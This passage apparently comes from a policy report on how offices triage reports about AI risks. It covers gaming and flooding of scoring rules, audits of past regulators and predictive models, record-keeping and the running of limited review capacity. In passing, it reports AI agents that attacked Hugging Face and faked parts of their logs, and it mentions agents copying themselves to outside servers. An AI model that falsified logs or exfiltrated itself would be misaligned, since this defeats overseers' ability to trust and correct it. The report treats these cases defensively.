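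The percentages may not carry over to AI risk reports. The app recorded what people did, so participants who wanted more texts on their record had to send them, while someone filing a report only has to type a false answer. The weekly payouts were also small, close to the size of a typical loan from such apps, around $5. A company that faces an investigation has far more to lose, so publishing a rule could do more damage than it did in Nairobi. The phone data also explained only about 2% of the variation in income to begin with.

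### Does secrecy protect a method?

The Nairobi experiment supports the common argument for keeping a rule secret, since the standard rule worked better when participants didn't know it. But the researchers made the secrecy unusually complete by never giving participants a secret challenge about an outcome whose formula they had already seen. Outside an experiment, people talk to each other, and Hardt and colleagues point out that a rule can leak and that outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. In Germany, volunteers collected people's credit reports to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company.

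Complexity doesn't offer much protection either. Nobody can work out an EPSS score by hand, but its developers have published the kinds of data it uses, and Ikar needed only that information to game it. Gaming can take a different form when the formula is unknown. Before Colombian officials had their formula, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify for benefits, and some mayors held extra interviews just before elections.

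Keeping a scoring rule secret can also increase its errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that expects applicants to game its rule and has raised its approval threshold to compensate, but keeps the rule secret. Applicants guess the rule from the results of people they know. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the lender's error rate when applicants have to guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it.

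In a simulation of gaming on 20,222 loan requests from an American lending site, keeping the scoring rule secret raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few other decisions, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. Much of the added error came from rejecting good applicants. When applicants knew little, the lender rejected about half of the good ones it would have approved under a public rule, because those applicants changed the wrong things or didn't change enough. Applicants with few social connections did worst.

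The result depends on the raised cutoff. Ghalme and colleagues prove that opacity does harm only under certain conditions, and they found cases in which it helped. The price of opacity also applies to a rule that already allows for gaming, whereas the standard rule that worked better when kept secret in Nairobi made no such allowance. An office that keeps its rule secret should therefore be careful about also raising its cutoff to allow for gaming, because the higher cutoff will shut out some honest reporters who don't know what to send.

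Keeping the scoring rule for AI reports secret works least well against companies, where the office needs secrecy most. A company that files every month can see which of its reports led to questions and adjust the next one. Someone who files only once can't learn the rule this way. The criteria that decide what a company must report are also in public laws, so regulators can't hide them. Secrecy would mostly hide the rule from ordinary reporters, and it would also make the office harder to hold to account.

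### Flooding the queue

Flooding works against every method because it uses up investigators' time instead of changing how a particular report ranks. In the earlier example, the office receives 1,000 reports a month and investigates the 100 with the highest point scores, 12 of which are serious. Suppose somebody adds 100 padded reports that tie with the genuine top 100. The office then picks 100 of the 200 at random, so on average it investigates 50 genuine reports and finds 6 serious cases instead of 12.

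The flooder has halved the number of serious cases found by making the queue only a tenth longer. With 300 padded reports, the office would find 3 on average. If the padded reports scored higher than the genuine ones, 100 of them would take every place and the office would find none. This takes little work now that a language model can write a hundred different reports in minutes.

Point scores are the easiest to flood because the cutoff is public and there are few possible totals, so a flooder can easily tie with genuine reports. A learned predictor gives finer scores, so a flooder would have to guess which reports it ranks highest. But flooding could damage the predictor for longer, because investigators would record the padded reports as not serious, and the next round of training would lower the scores of genuine reports that resembled them. Under any method, a flooder could also use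 a question about repeated complaints to push one company's product up the queue.

A quick check before the full investigation would recover most of the loss. If staff could spot a padded report in a tenth of the time an investigation takes, checking all 200 reports would take as long as 20 investigations. If the check removed every padded report and no genuine ones, the office could investigate 80 of the remaining 100 and find 9.6 serious cases on average. If the check missed a fifth of the padded reports, it would find 8.

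Counting people rather than messages also helps, as in the original GitHub measure, though a determined flooder can create many identities. The office could give each extra report about the same failure less weight than the one before, as vigiRank does for drug reactions.

### Making false reports expensive

The strongest defence is to base the score on facts that the reporter doesn't control. A company that triages reports about its own products can look up how many earlier flags an account has instead of asking the reporter. A regulator can ask the customer who suffered the failure as well as the company that made the model. Logs are better evidence than a description, but they aren't proof. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their logs. Tamper-resistant logs, which American agencies now recommend, would be harder to fake.

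Staff should check the answers that earn the most points before the score takes effect. In the earlier point score, a claim that the system broke its operator's limits is worth three points, so checking that answer would help most. Checking only reports above the cutoff would catch exaggeration but miss understatement. The office could discourage companies from leaving answers blank by scoring each blank as the most worrying answer. It should not do this for members of the public, who often don't know the answer, because a nearly empty form would then go to the front of the queue. Merging reports about the same event and scoring them together would remove the gain from splitting one event across several reports.

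Random checks backed by penalties can deter faking. In the example with a cutoff of 5, faking one point cost 0.8 and success was worth 2. If the office checks one filing in ten at random and a false answer brings a penalty of 15, the expected penalty is 1.5. Faking even one point then costs 2.3 in total, which is more than success is worth. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies this risk of an audit as a deterrent that earlier theory left out.

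The same penalty could deter honest people from reporting. A user who gains nothing from filing a report may keep quiet to avoid even a small chance of being punished for a mistake. Penalties therefore suit companies, which have the records and lawyers to get their answers right, and they should apply to statements that a company knew were false. For everyone else, the worst consequence of a bad report should probably be a lower priority for their next one.

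## What an auditor can check

Report B in the earlier example described a hospital chatbot that recommended ten times the correct dose. The office didn't investigate the report because it scored 3 points, below the cutoff of 4. Suppose that four months later the same chatbot gives the same advice at another hospital and a patient dies. To work out why nobody investigated the first report, an auditor will want to know what information the office recorded, which version of its method it was using at the time, and whether it calculated the score correctly. The auditor will also ask why the report ranked below the ones the office investigated, and whether similar reports were treated the same way.

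### An audit of a car-safety regulator

American auditors faced these questions in 2015. General Motors had recalled 8.7 million cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position, which shut down the engine and disabled the air bags. By that June, the company's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, had received data on the defect as early as 2003 but never identified it.

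NHTSA's staff decided case by case which problems to pursue. In November 2007 they considered a proposal to investigate air bags that had failed to open in two GM models, and they decided against it. Nobody recorded why, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015). Five months earlier, GM had sent NHTSA a state trooper's report that named the ignition switch as a possible cause in a fatal crash. Two employees reviewed it without noting the link. The auditors could establish what NHTSA had received and when, but they had to rely on what officials told them years later about its reasons.

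They also couldn't show that similar complaints got similar treatment. About 330 complaints arrived each day, and screeners set aside roughly 90% of them. Half the screeners said they did not consistently search for related complaints.

### What recomputing a point score proves

With a published point score, the auditor's first checks on report B take a few minutes. The four answers on file add up to 0 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, below the cutoff of 4 in the version in force that month. The office also left all other reports with a total of 3 unopened. The auditor can just as easily see that the score is low because the published questions leave out severity.

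These checks don't test whether the reviewer's answers were right. The reviewer answered no to "Did the system break limits its operator had set?" If the hospital had instructed the chatbot never to exceed the maximum dose in its drug guide, the right answer was yes, which is worth three points, and report B should have scored 6, more than report A. To find this error, the auditor needs the hospital's instructions and the reviewer's reasons for answering no. The office can also ask two people who don't know about the death to score the original report again. A different total would show that the result depended on who read the report, but it wouldn't prove that the first reviewer was careless, since reviewers often disagree.

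NHTSA's data had the same weakness. Manufacturers had to sort incidents into 24 categories, although an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components. Staff told the auditors that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid classifying an incident as a fire. One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA could inspect manufacturers' records but had never done so, and relied on what one of its directors called the "honor system". The Hugging Face breach showed that published legal criteria can be just as hard to apply consistently.

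Short forms contain fewer mistakes. American courts use a score called COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 factors, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. At that rate, 73% of forms with exactly 130 entries would contain an error, compared with 4% of forms with the four questions in the office's point score.

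### Five kinds of access to a predictor

Opening a learned predictor's code and explaining its scores are different kinds of transparency, and each lets an auditor answer different questions. If the office had used such a predictor, somebody would probably have told the auditor that it was transparent on the basis of either one.

| What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
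|---|---|---|
| The source code | How the software turns inputs into a score | The weights, if they are in a separate file |
| The training data | Which past reports and labels shaped the weights | What score report B got |
| The saved model and report B's inputs | Whether the software really produced the score on file | Whether the score was any good |
| An explanation of the score | Which inputs supposedly held the report down | Whether the explanation is right |
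| An independent test | How often serious reports rank high | Why this one ranked low |

In Houston, access to code was not enough to verify teachers' scores. Between 2011 and 2015, the school district rated many of its teachers with a secret formula, owned by the software company SAS, that compared their students' progress on tests with the state average. Teachers sued, and their expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could. The expert still could not reproduce the scores, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). The district admitted that it did not check the scores either.

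Each Houston score also depended on other teachers' data, so a mistake in one teacher's data could change other teachers' scores. The district refused to correct individual scores promptly because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher. An AI office that opens the 100 highest-scoring reports has a milder form of this problem. Report B's score might be right, but to check its rank, an auditor needs the scores of all the other reports in the queue that day.

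EPSS predicts attacks on software flaws. FIRST, the organization behind it, publishes the system's general methods, its results and the scores for every past day. An auditor can therefore look up the score a flaw had on the day a company decided not to patch it, and outsiders can test the scores against later attacks. But FIRST doesn't share the data, the model or the source code, as Koscinski and colleagues note, so outsiders can't recalculate a score or look for gaps in the training data. An office that handles confidential reports can't publish their scores as freely, but it could give an auditor a similar archive of past scores.

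To check a model rater, the auditor needs the exact model, the scale, the instructions and the full text the model received. Nobody can repeat the rating if the model's maker has withdrawn it, so the office has a reason to use an open-weight model that it can store. Because ratings vary from run to run, the auditor should repeat the rating perhaps 20 times. If 15 of the runs would have escalated report B, the office was unlucky and its procedure depended too much on a single run. The auditor can also remove the name of the chatbot's maker and see whether the ratings change.

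### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Explanation software such as SHAP approximates an opaque model after the fact. Rudin argues that "explanations must be wrong" in at least some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a user can't tell which.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while using inputs that the model doesn't. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that used only those two could produce the same pattern. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race. Likewise, if anonymous reports tend to be short, a triage predictor that penalizes short reports could appear to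 penalize anonymous ones.

Rudin proposes using models that people can read instead. She argues that on tables of meaningful variables, they are usually about as accurate as complex ones. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules that used only age, sex and past offences did about as well as COMPAS. She proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. An AI office could easily adopt the weaker version by fitting a point score to the past reports used to train its predictor and publishing how accurate each one is.

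*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) accepts her claim about accuracy for tables but points out that opaque models do better on images and sound. It adds that an existing opaque system can only be explained after the fact. AI risk reports are mostly free text, on which opaque models probably do better too. Even on hospital tables, eCART, which had extra inputs, beat the public point scores.

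Other critics say that an imperfect explanation can still be useful. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't describe how the experts reached their judgements. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted the areas that had influenced it. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its inputs. But they also report evidence against their view. In one study, people trusted explanations with no content about as much as real ones, and in another, explanations made people rely too heavily on the software. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) recommends refining such methods and testing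 them systematically instead of dropping them.

These replies mostly assume that the people giving and receiving an explanation want the same thing. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls such situations cooperative and gives debugging as an example. A bank that has refused somebody a loan, however, has a reason to choose whichever explanation is hardest to challenge. An audit after a death is closer to the bank's situation, because the office that skipped the report also explains why.

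Suppose an invented predictor adds 2 points if a report describes a system breaking its limits and 1 point if there have been earlier complaints about the product. Report B, as the office recorded it, has neither. For a simple sum like this, SHAP calculates each input's effect by multiplying its weight by the difference between the report's value and the average in a comparison group, so the office can change the effects by choosing a different group.

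| Comparison group | Describe broken limits | Have earlier complaints | Effect of no broken limits | Effect of no earlier complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 10% | 50% | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Reports the office opened | 60% | 70% | −1.2 | −0.7 |

Compared with all reports, report B ranked low mainly because nobody had complained before, which makes the office look blameless. Compared with only the reports the office opened, it ranked low mainly because the predictor gives so much weight to broken limits, which looks like a design flaw. Both explanations are correct, but the auditor should ask for the second, because the question is why the office opened those reports and not this one. The office should commit to a comparison group before anything goes wrong.

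Bordt and colleagues conclude that testing a model's decisions directly is usually better. An auditor with a working copy of the predictor could change one answer at a time in report B and see which changes would have put the report in the top 100. Explanations still suit the office's own staff, who want to find the predictor's faults and have no reason to fool themselves.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

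Independent testing can reveal problems that auditors would miss with the other kinds of access. Epic, which makes the Deterioration Index, also sells hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model's first version when University of Michigan researchers published what they called the first independent test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis.

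| | Epic's figures | Michigan's test |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Sepsis cases found | – | 33% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | – | 12% |
| Share of stays with an alert | – | 18% |

Alerts on a random 18% of stays would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model did less than twice as well as chance. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics, so it rarely helped where doctors had been slow.

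According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model first and that Michigan's cutoff suited teams that want to flag many patients. A different cutoff would change the number of alerts but not the AUROC. Epic also denied that the model was secret, because hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. If so, hospitals with access to the formula used the model for years without learning how poorly it could perform, even though the first version was a logistic regression, a type of model that people can read.

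Epic's sepsis model had problems in its inputs and its labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise. The model also counted antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, and doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect it. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had received treatments or medical tests. A triage predictor would have the same flaw if one of its inputs recorded whether a senior investigator had looked at the report.

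Results also vary by site. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022, built from boosted trees and adjusted to each hospital's data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The second version is harder to interpret, but it did better at every site. However, finding 60% of sepsis cases required a cutoff of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, and only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years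 after the Michigan study.

An AI office that buys a predictor should test it on its own reports, regardless of the vendor's figures and whether or not the office can read the formula. The test requires opening some of the reports the office would otherwise skip.

### When the law requires reasons

The Houston teachers won on a narrow point, that they had no meaningful way to check whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly from the right data. The court found that the district was therefore putting their jobs at risk without due process. On the separate question of whether the scores measured good teaching, the court ruled for the district, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". SAS could keep its secrets, but a public agency could not base dismissals on them. The ruling let the teachers' claim go ahead without deciding the whole case, and the two sides settled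 that October, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*.

The case would rarely help someone whose AI report went unread. The teachers had a legal right to their jobs, but someone who sends a tip to a regulator usually has no legal right to an investigation. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. A company that loses a licence or pays a fine because of a secret score would have a stronger claim.

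Europe's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right might apply to reports below the cutoff, since no person looks at them. The sender would have to show that the decision significantly affected them, which is plausible for someone reporting a threat to their own safety but not for most others. Even then, Rudin notes, it is unclear whether an explanation has to be accurate or faithful to the model.

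Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems listed in the Act. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask what role the system played in the decision and what the main reasons for it were. The list includes systems that prioritize emergency calls but does not mention the triage of reports about AI, so an AI company's safety queue would probably fall outside it. A checklist that people wrote and apply by hand isn't an AI system under the Act. The right is more likely to matter if an authority used a listed system to act against someone named in a report.

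Without a clear duty to disclose, a company may give outsiders very little. British Columbia is suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and its attorney general said the company had refused to share the suspect's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company challenged the order in court (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI followed its own rules until they see the account's record and the criteria that reviewers applied.

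### The minimum record

The Houston court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the laboratory samples no longer existed and couldn't be retested. In triage, the report as it first arrived is the equivalent of the sample, and an office that keeps only a summary or a score no longer has it.

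| Method | What the office should keep |
|---|---|
| Every method | The original report and any later additions, with dates; the whole queue that day, with scores; the cutoff or capacity; the decision and who made it |
| Case-by-case judgement | The reader's reason, written at the time, and any similar reports the reader looked up |
| Transparent rule | A dated copy of the questions, points and cutoff; each answer, who gave it and the evidence for it |
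| Learned predictor | The model file and software version; the inputs as they stood when it scored the report; the training reports and labels; its latest test results |
| Model rater | The exact model version and settings; the scale and full instructions; the output of every run; a copy of the model if its weights are open |

Writing down reasons is the main burden. With case-by-case judgement, spending one minute on the reasons for each of the 900 reports that the office skips every month would take 15 hours. The scoring methods avoid most of this work because the inputs and the score already record the grounds for the decision.

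An office could also publish a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, for each version of its rule or model. An auditor can then confirm that the model the office provides is the one that ranked report B, without the office making the model public.

Somebody also has to check that staff keep these records. In 2011, NHTSA's auditors recommended that the agency log every review of a complaint, keep the documents from before an investigation and record what its decision panel did. U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016), a follow-up audit, counted a recommendation as consistently applied if NHTSA had followed it in 90% of the cases reviewed. An auditor could use the same test on a sample of skipped AI reports. GovAI wants lawmakers to specify which data AI developers must preserve and to require independent investigations of serious incidents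 and near misses.

Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must keep their documentation on serious incidents for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). That rule doesn't help with a report the company never recognized as serious. Five years may also be too short. GM began its recall more than six years after NHTSA turned down the 2007 proposal, so under a five-year limit the regulator could have destroyed the file before anyone knew it mattered.

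## Running the queue: limited capacity, overrides and random checks

Good records let an office explain why it didn't open a report. The office also has to decide each month which reports to investigate with its limited capacity, when staff may overrule the method, and how to find out what it is missing. The study closest to this problem simulates a regulator that receives twice as much work as it can do.

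### Four policies for an overloaded regulator

In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulate a regulator that receives about 42 reports a month: 25 from ordinary users, 12 from public testing events and 5 from experts. The simulation gives each report random values for the work needed to handle it, the damage the risk could do, and its "accessibility", meaning how easily somebody could encounter or exploit the risk.

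The researchers ran four policies 100 times each, over 15 simulated months. The first takes reports in order of arrival, and the second takes them at random. The third, priority ranking, favours reports that combine high accessibility with high damage. The fourth does the same but gives extra weight to reports that widen the range of risks covered.

| Policy | Average damage per handled report | Average work per handled report | Damage handled per unit of work |
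|---|---|---|---|
| Priority ranking | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority with a diversity term | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |
| Random order | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |

The first column overstates the benefit of priority ranking, because high-priority reports took more work and the regulator could handle fewer of them. Per unit of work, priority ranking dealt with 2.4 times as much damage as first come, first served, rather than 3.1 times. The diversity term reduced the damage dealt with per unit of work by only about 5%, which seems acceptable for covering more kinds of risk. The gap between random order and order of arrival is probably due to chance, since neither uses any information about damage and a few enormous cases dominate the averages.

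Real offices should expect a smaller gain from ranking. The simulated regulator knows exactly how much damage each reported problem could cause, but the two reviewers in the MIT pilot often disagreed about severity.

The researchers also assumed most of what drives the results, choosing the number of reports, the damage and the workload to loosely resemble earlier studies. In their setup, expert reports are rare, take a lot of work to handle and can describe severe damage, while users' reports are common and describe mild damage. Priority ranking handled a larger share of expert reports mostly because of these choices. The paper is also inconsistent about the damage in expert reports, scaling it by 500 in the main text and by 250 in the appendix.

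### Reporters who give up

Cebrian and colleagues then let the regulator's choices affect what people report. Each group of reporters has an incentive level, which starts to change once the regulator handles more or less of the group's reports than it expects:

next month's incentive = this month's incentive × (1 + γ × (share handled − share expected))

Here γ sets how quickly reporters react, and the incentive can't fall below 0.5 or rise above 1.5. Suppose γ is 0.5 and every group expects the regulator to handle half of its reports (these figures are invented). If the regulator handles 30% of users' reports, their incentive drops by 10% a month and reaches the floor in the seventh month. If it handles 80% of experts' reports, their incentive reaches the ceiling in the third month. If reporting changes in proportion to the incentive, the regulator would eventually receive about 12 reports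 a month from users instead of 25, and 7 or 8 from experts instead of 5.

A second rule makes each type of risk rarer when the regulator handles reports about it, and lets the risk return at a fixed rate. In the simulation, security and alignment problems declined, while user experience and content moderation problems came back. The regulator would have heard less about the returning problems because the users who reported them had lost interest.

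No actual reporters took part in any of this, so both rules are guesses. The first is plausible, but people may care more about getting a reply than an investigation, and a reply takes much less work. Someone who fears for their safety will probably report regardless of what happened last time. An office could test the rule on its own records by checking whether people whose reports it skipped file again less often than people whose reports it opened.

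The researchers also tried the policies on 152,296 conversations marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. These were conversations rather than reports, and nobody had recorded whether they led to harm, so the researchers used scores from Detoxify, a program that rates offensive language. They set a conversation's potential damage at 500 times its highest toxicity score and based its accessibility on its number of turns, up to ten. A long exchange of insults would therefore rank near the top, while a polite request for help making a poison could rank near the bottom. Priority ranking did bring the high-scoring conversations forward, but sorting by any score would do the same, so this result is not evidence that the ranking would have reduced harm.

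### Adding up logarithms

The simulation's priority formula is

priority = ln(1 + accessibility × damage)

Cebrian and colleagues take the logarithm so that extreme values don't dominate. This doesn't change a simple ranking, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm. It matters when an office adds priorities together, as in the paper's priority policy, which chooses the set of reports with the highest total priority that fits the month's capacity.

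Suppose two reports each have an accessibility of 0.9, a damage of 100 and a priority of 4.5, for a combined priority of 9.0. A third report has an accessibility of 0.2, a damage of 5,000 and a priority of 6.9. If the first two together take as much work as the third, the office handles the first two, even though accessibility times damage totals 180 for the pair and 1,000 for the third. The office would choose the third only if its product were above about 8,300, or 46 times the pair's total.

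The simulation probably did not have this problem. Maximizing the total favours reports that need little work, since several of them fit in the place of one that needs a lot, but the average work per handled report rose under priority ranking. So the program seems to have sorted the reports and worked down the list instead. An office that followed the published definition would get different results.

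Any office that fits reports of different sizes into a budget should therefore add up expected harm, not its logarithm. Broad severity bands with a published cap would be enough to keep a wild guess from outweighing everything else.

### Three categories for 100,000 flaws

The largest recent change to a real queue was at the National Vulnerability Database, where analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products to entries for software flaws. NIST, the standards agency that runs the database, no longer aims to do this for every flaw. According to NIST (2026), submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Analysts processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

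On 15 April 2026 the agency switched to a published checklist. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* lists the three categories that get priority:

- flaws on the US government's list of those already under attack
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, such as operating systems, web browsers and backup tools

A flaw needs to fit only one of these categories to be scheduled for processing. All others stay in the catalogue, labelled as not scheduled. The agency also applied this label to its whole backlog from before March 2026. Anyone can email a request to process a particular flaw, and staff will do so as resources allow. The agency concedes that the categories may miss some high-impact flaws, and it relies on these requests to catch them.

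An office for AI reports could copy much of this. The label openly marks skipped entries, so users who depend on one can look elsewhere. But the request route works only if somebody outside knows about the flaw and cares enough to write. Software flaws are public, so thousands of security teams can check the ones the agency skipped. Most AI reports are confidential, and often only the person who sent the report could ask for a second look. It would also be easy to flood the office with requests.

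A checklist also needs deadlines. The agency already prioritized flaws under attack before April, but the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) criticizes it for never defining how quickly analysts should process them. The auditors considered one weekday reasonable and found that analysts had missed that deadline for 34% of the 226 flaws they checked. SecurityWeek reports that the new goal for flaws under attack is one day.

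Forecasts of the workload were also poor. The auditors projected in May that the 2026 total would pass 60,000, and a Cisco engineer had forecast 70,135, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The total had passed 100,000 by 18 November, according to Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026). If analysts only match their 2025 record, they will process at most about 40% of the year's flaws. A fixed list of categories doesn't adjust to the volume of flaws. If the three categories alone produce more flaws than analysts can handle, the agency needs a second rule for choosing among those flaws.

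The agency hopes automation will close part of the gap. It asked the public for ideas in August (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*) and has started building an AI agent to help process entries (NIST, 2026, *ITL AI Webinar*). An agent that fills in the details of a flaw would add capacity without changing the published rule for which flaws come first.

### When staff overrule the score

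The child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County provided an accidental test of overrides. From August 2016, staff who decided which calls to investigate saw a risk score from 1 to 20. They needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call if the model that predicted removal from home scored it 18 or more. The county later discovered that the software had misread some records, often as zero, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score.

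In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. Staff used the scores. They investigated about 45% of all calls both before and after the software arrived, but the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71% among calls whose correct score was in the approval range.

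They also corrected many of the errors. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the underrated calls they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls that the software flagged for approval, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

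De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff still heard what the caller said and could open the original records. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and the researchers don't know whether people hired later would do as well. An office that gives reviewers only a ranked list of scores would remove both advantages. It could have new reviewers judge some reports before seeing the score, which would give them practice and show how often they disagree with it.

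Better evidence on outcomes comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomized trial in Colorado that followed 4,681 children whose cases reached a county's child-protection teams between November 2020 and March 2022. The teams could see a risk score for about half of the families, chosen at random, and decided without one for the rest. Either way, they could investigate only about 30% of cases. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower, but with a p-value of 0.046, that difference could plausibly be due to chance.

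The teams got this result by investigating more of the children who later proved to be in danger and fewer of those who were in better health. They did not do this by following the score, since they were no more likely than before to investigate children with high scores. The score was based on a family's history and left out the new allegation, which the team could see. Grimon and Mills suggest that seeing the history in one number left the team more time to think about what had changed. They estimate that acting on the score alone would have done worse, but they could not test this experimentally because the law ruled out a group with no human decision.

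*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a second trial, covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, and later maltreatment referrals fell. Both trials support giving staff a score, but their results differ on whether the benefit comes from following it.

These results seem to conflict with the many studies in which formulas beat experts, perhaps partly because the Colorado formula lacked the most important fact about each case, the allegation. Reviewers would have just as much to add to a predictor for AI reports that used only an account's history and the product's name. If the model had read the full report, they would have less to add, and their overrides would more often be mistakes. Overrides can also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail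 in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. An AI office should check whether its overrides favour particular companies.

Moving a report up and moving one down carry different risks. A report that staff move up replaces the lowest-ranked report the office would otherwise have opened, and the office soon learns whether the swap was worthwhile. Suppose again that scores follow bell curves and the point score has an AUROC of 0.87, so that it finds 12 serious reports in its top 100. The last ten of those places then hold about 0.5 serious reports, a rate of 5%. Staff therefore break even if one in 20 of the reports they move up is serious, and a reviewer who has spotted a decisive fact that the score misses, like Meehl's broken leg, should do far better than that.

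When staff move a report down the queue, there is no such evidence because nobody investigates it. The office should ask for a second person's approval of the move, as Allegheny did for its highest scores, and later investigate a sample of these reports.

### A rule, a predictor and a random draw

Allegheny's procedure was already a combination of methods. Regulations required staff to investigate certain calls, such as those about sexual abuse or bodily injury, whatever the score. These made up 19% of the calls that had one. The score informed decisions about the rest, and staff could overrule it. An AI office could use the same structure and add random checks of the reports that it would otherwise skip. For an office that can investigate 100 of its 1,000 monthly reports, the places might divide like this, although the exact numbers are invented:

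| Places per month | How the office fills them |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 | A published list of facts that always escalate a report |
| 65, plus any left over from the list | The highest scores from a learned predictor |
| 5 | Reports that staff move up, with a written reason |
| 10 | A random draw from everything else |

The published list covers failures with too few past cases to train a predictor on. It might include an agent that has copied itself to an outside server, a threat against a named person, and a near miss that could have killed somebody. The list has to be much narrower than Allegheny's, because if 19% of the office's reports qualified, the list alone would produce 190 a month, almost twice the office's capacity. The office also needs to say in advance what happens when more than 20 reports qualify in a month. The simplest rule is to give the extra reports places that would have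 gone to the predictor's picks, and to tell the office's funders when this happens.

The predictor orders the large middle of the queue, where the office has the most past verdicts. If there are too few verdicts to train a predictor, a point score can order it instead. Outsiders can fully recompute only the first row, but the combination limits the damage an opaque predictor can do, because the predictor can't push a report off the published list and doesn't control the 15 places for staff choices and random checks.

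The draw must be random, because staff who choose reports by hand will tend to pick ones that look interesting. The office could publish a hash of the month's queue and then use the next public lottery numbers to make the draw, so that an auditor can repeat it. Investigators shouldn't know which reports came from the draw, or they may take those less seriously.

### What ten random checks a month can find

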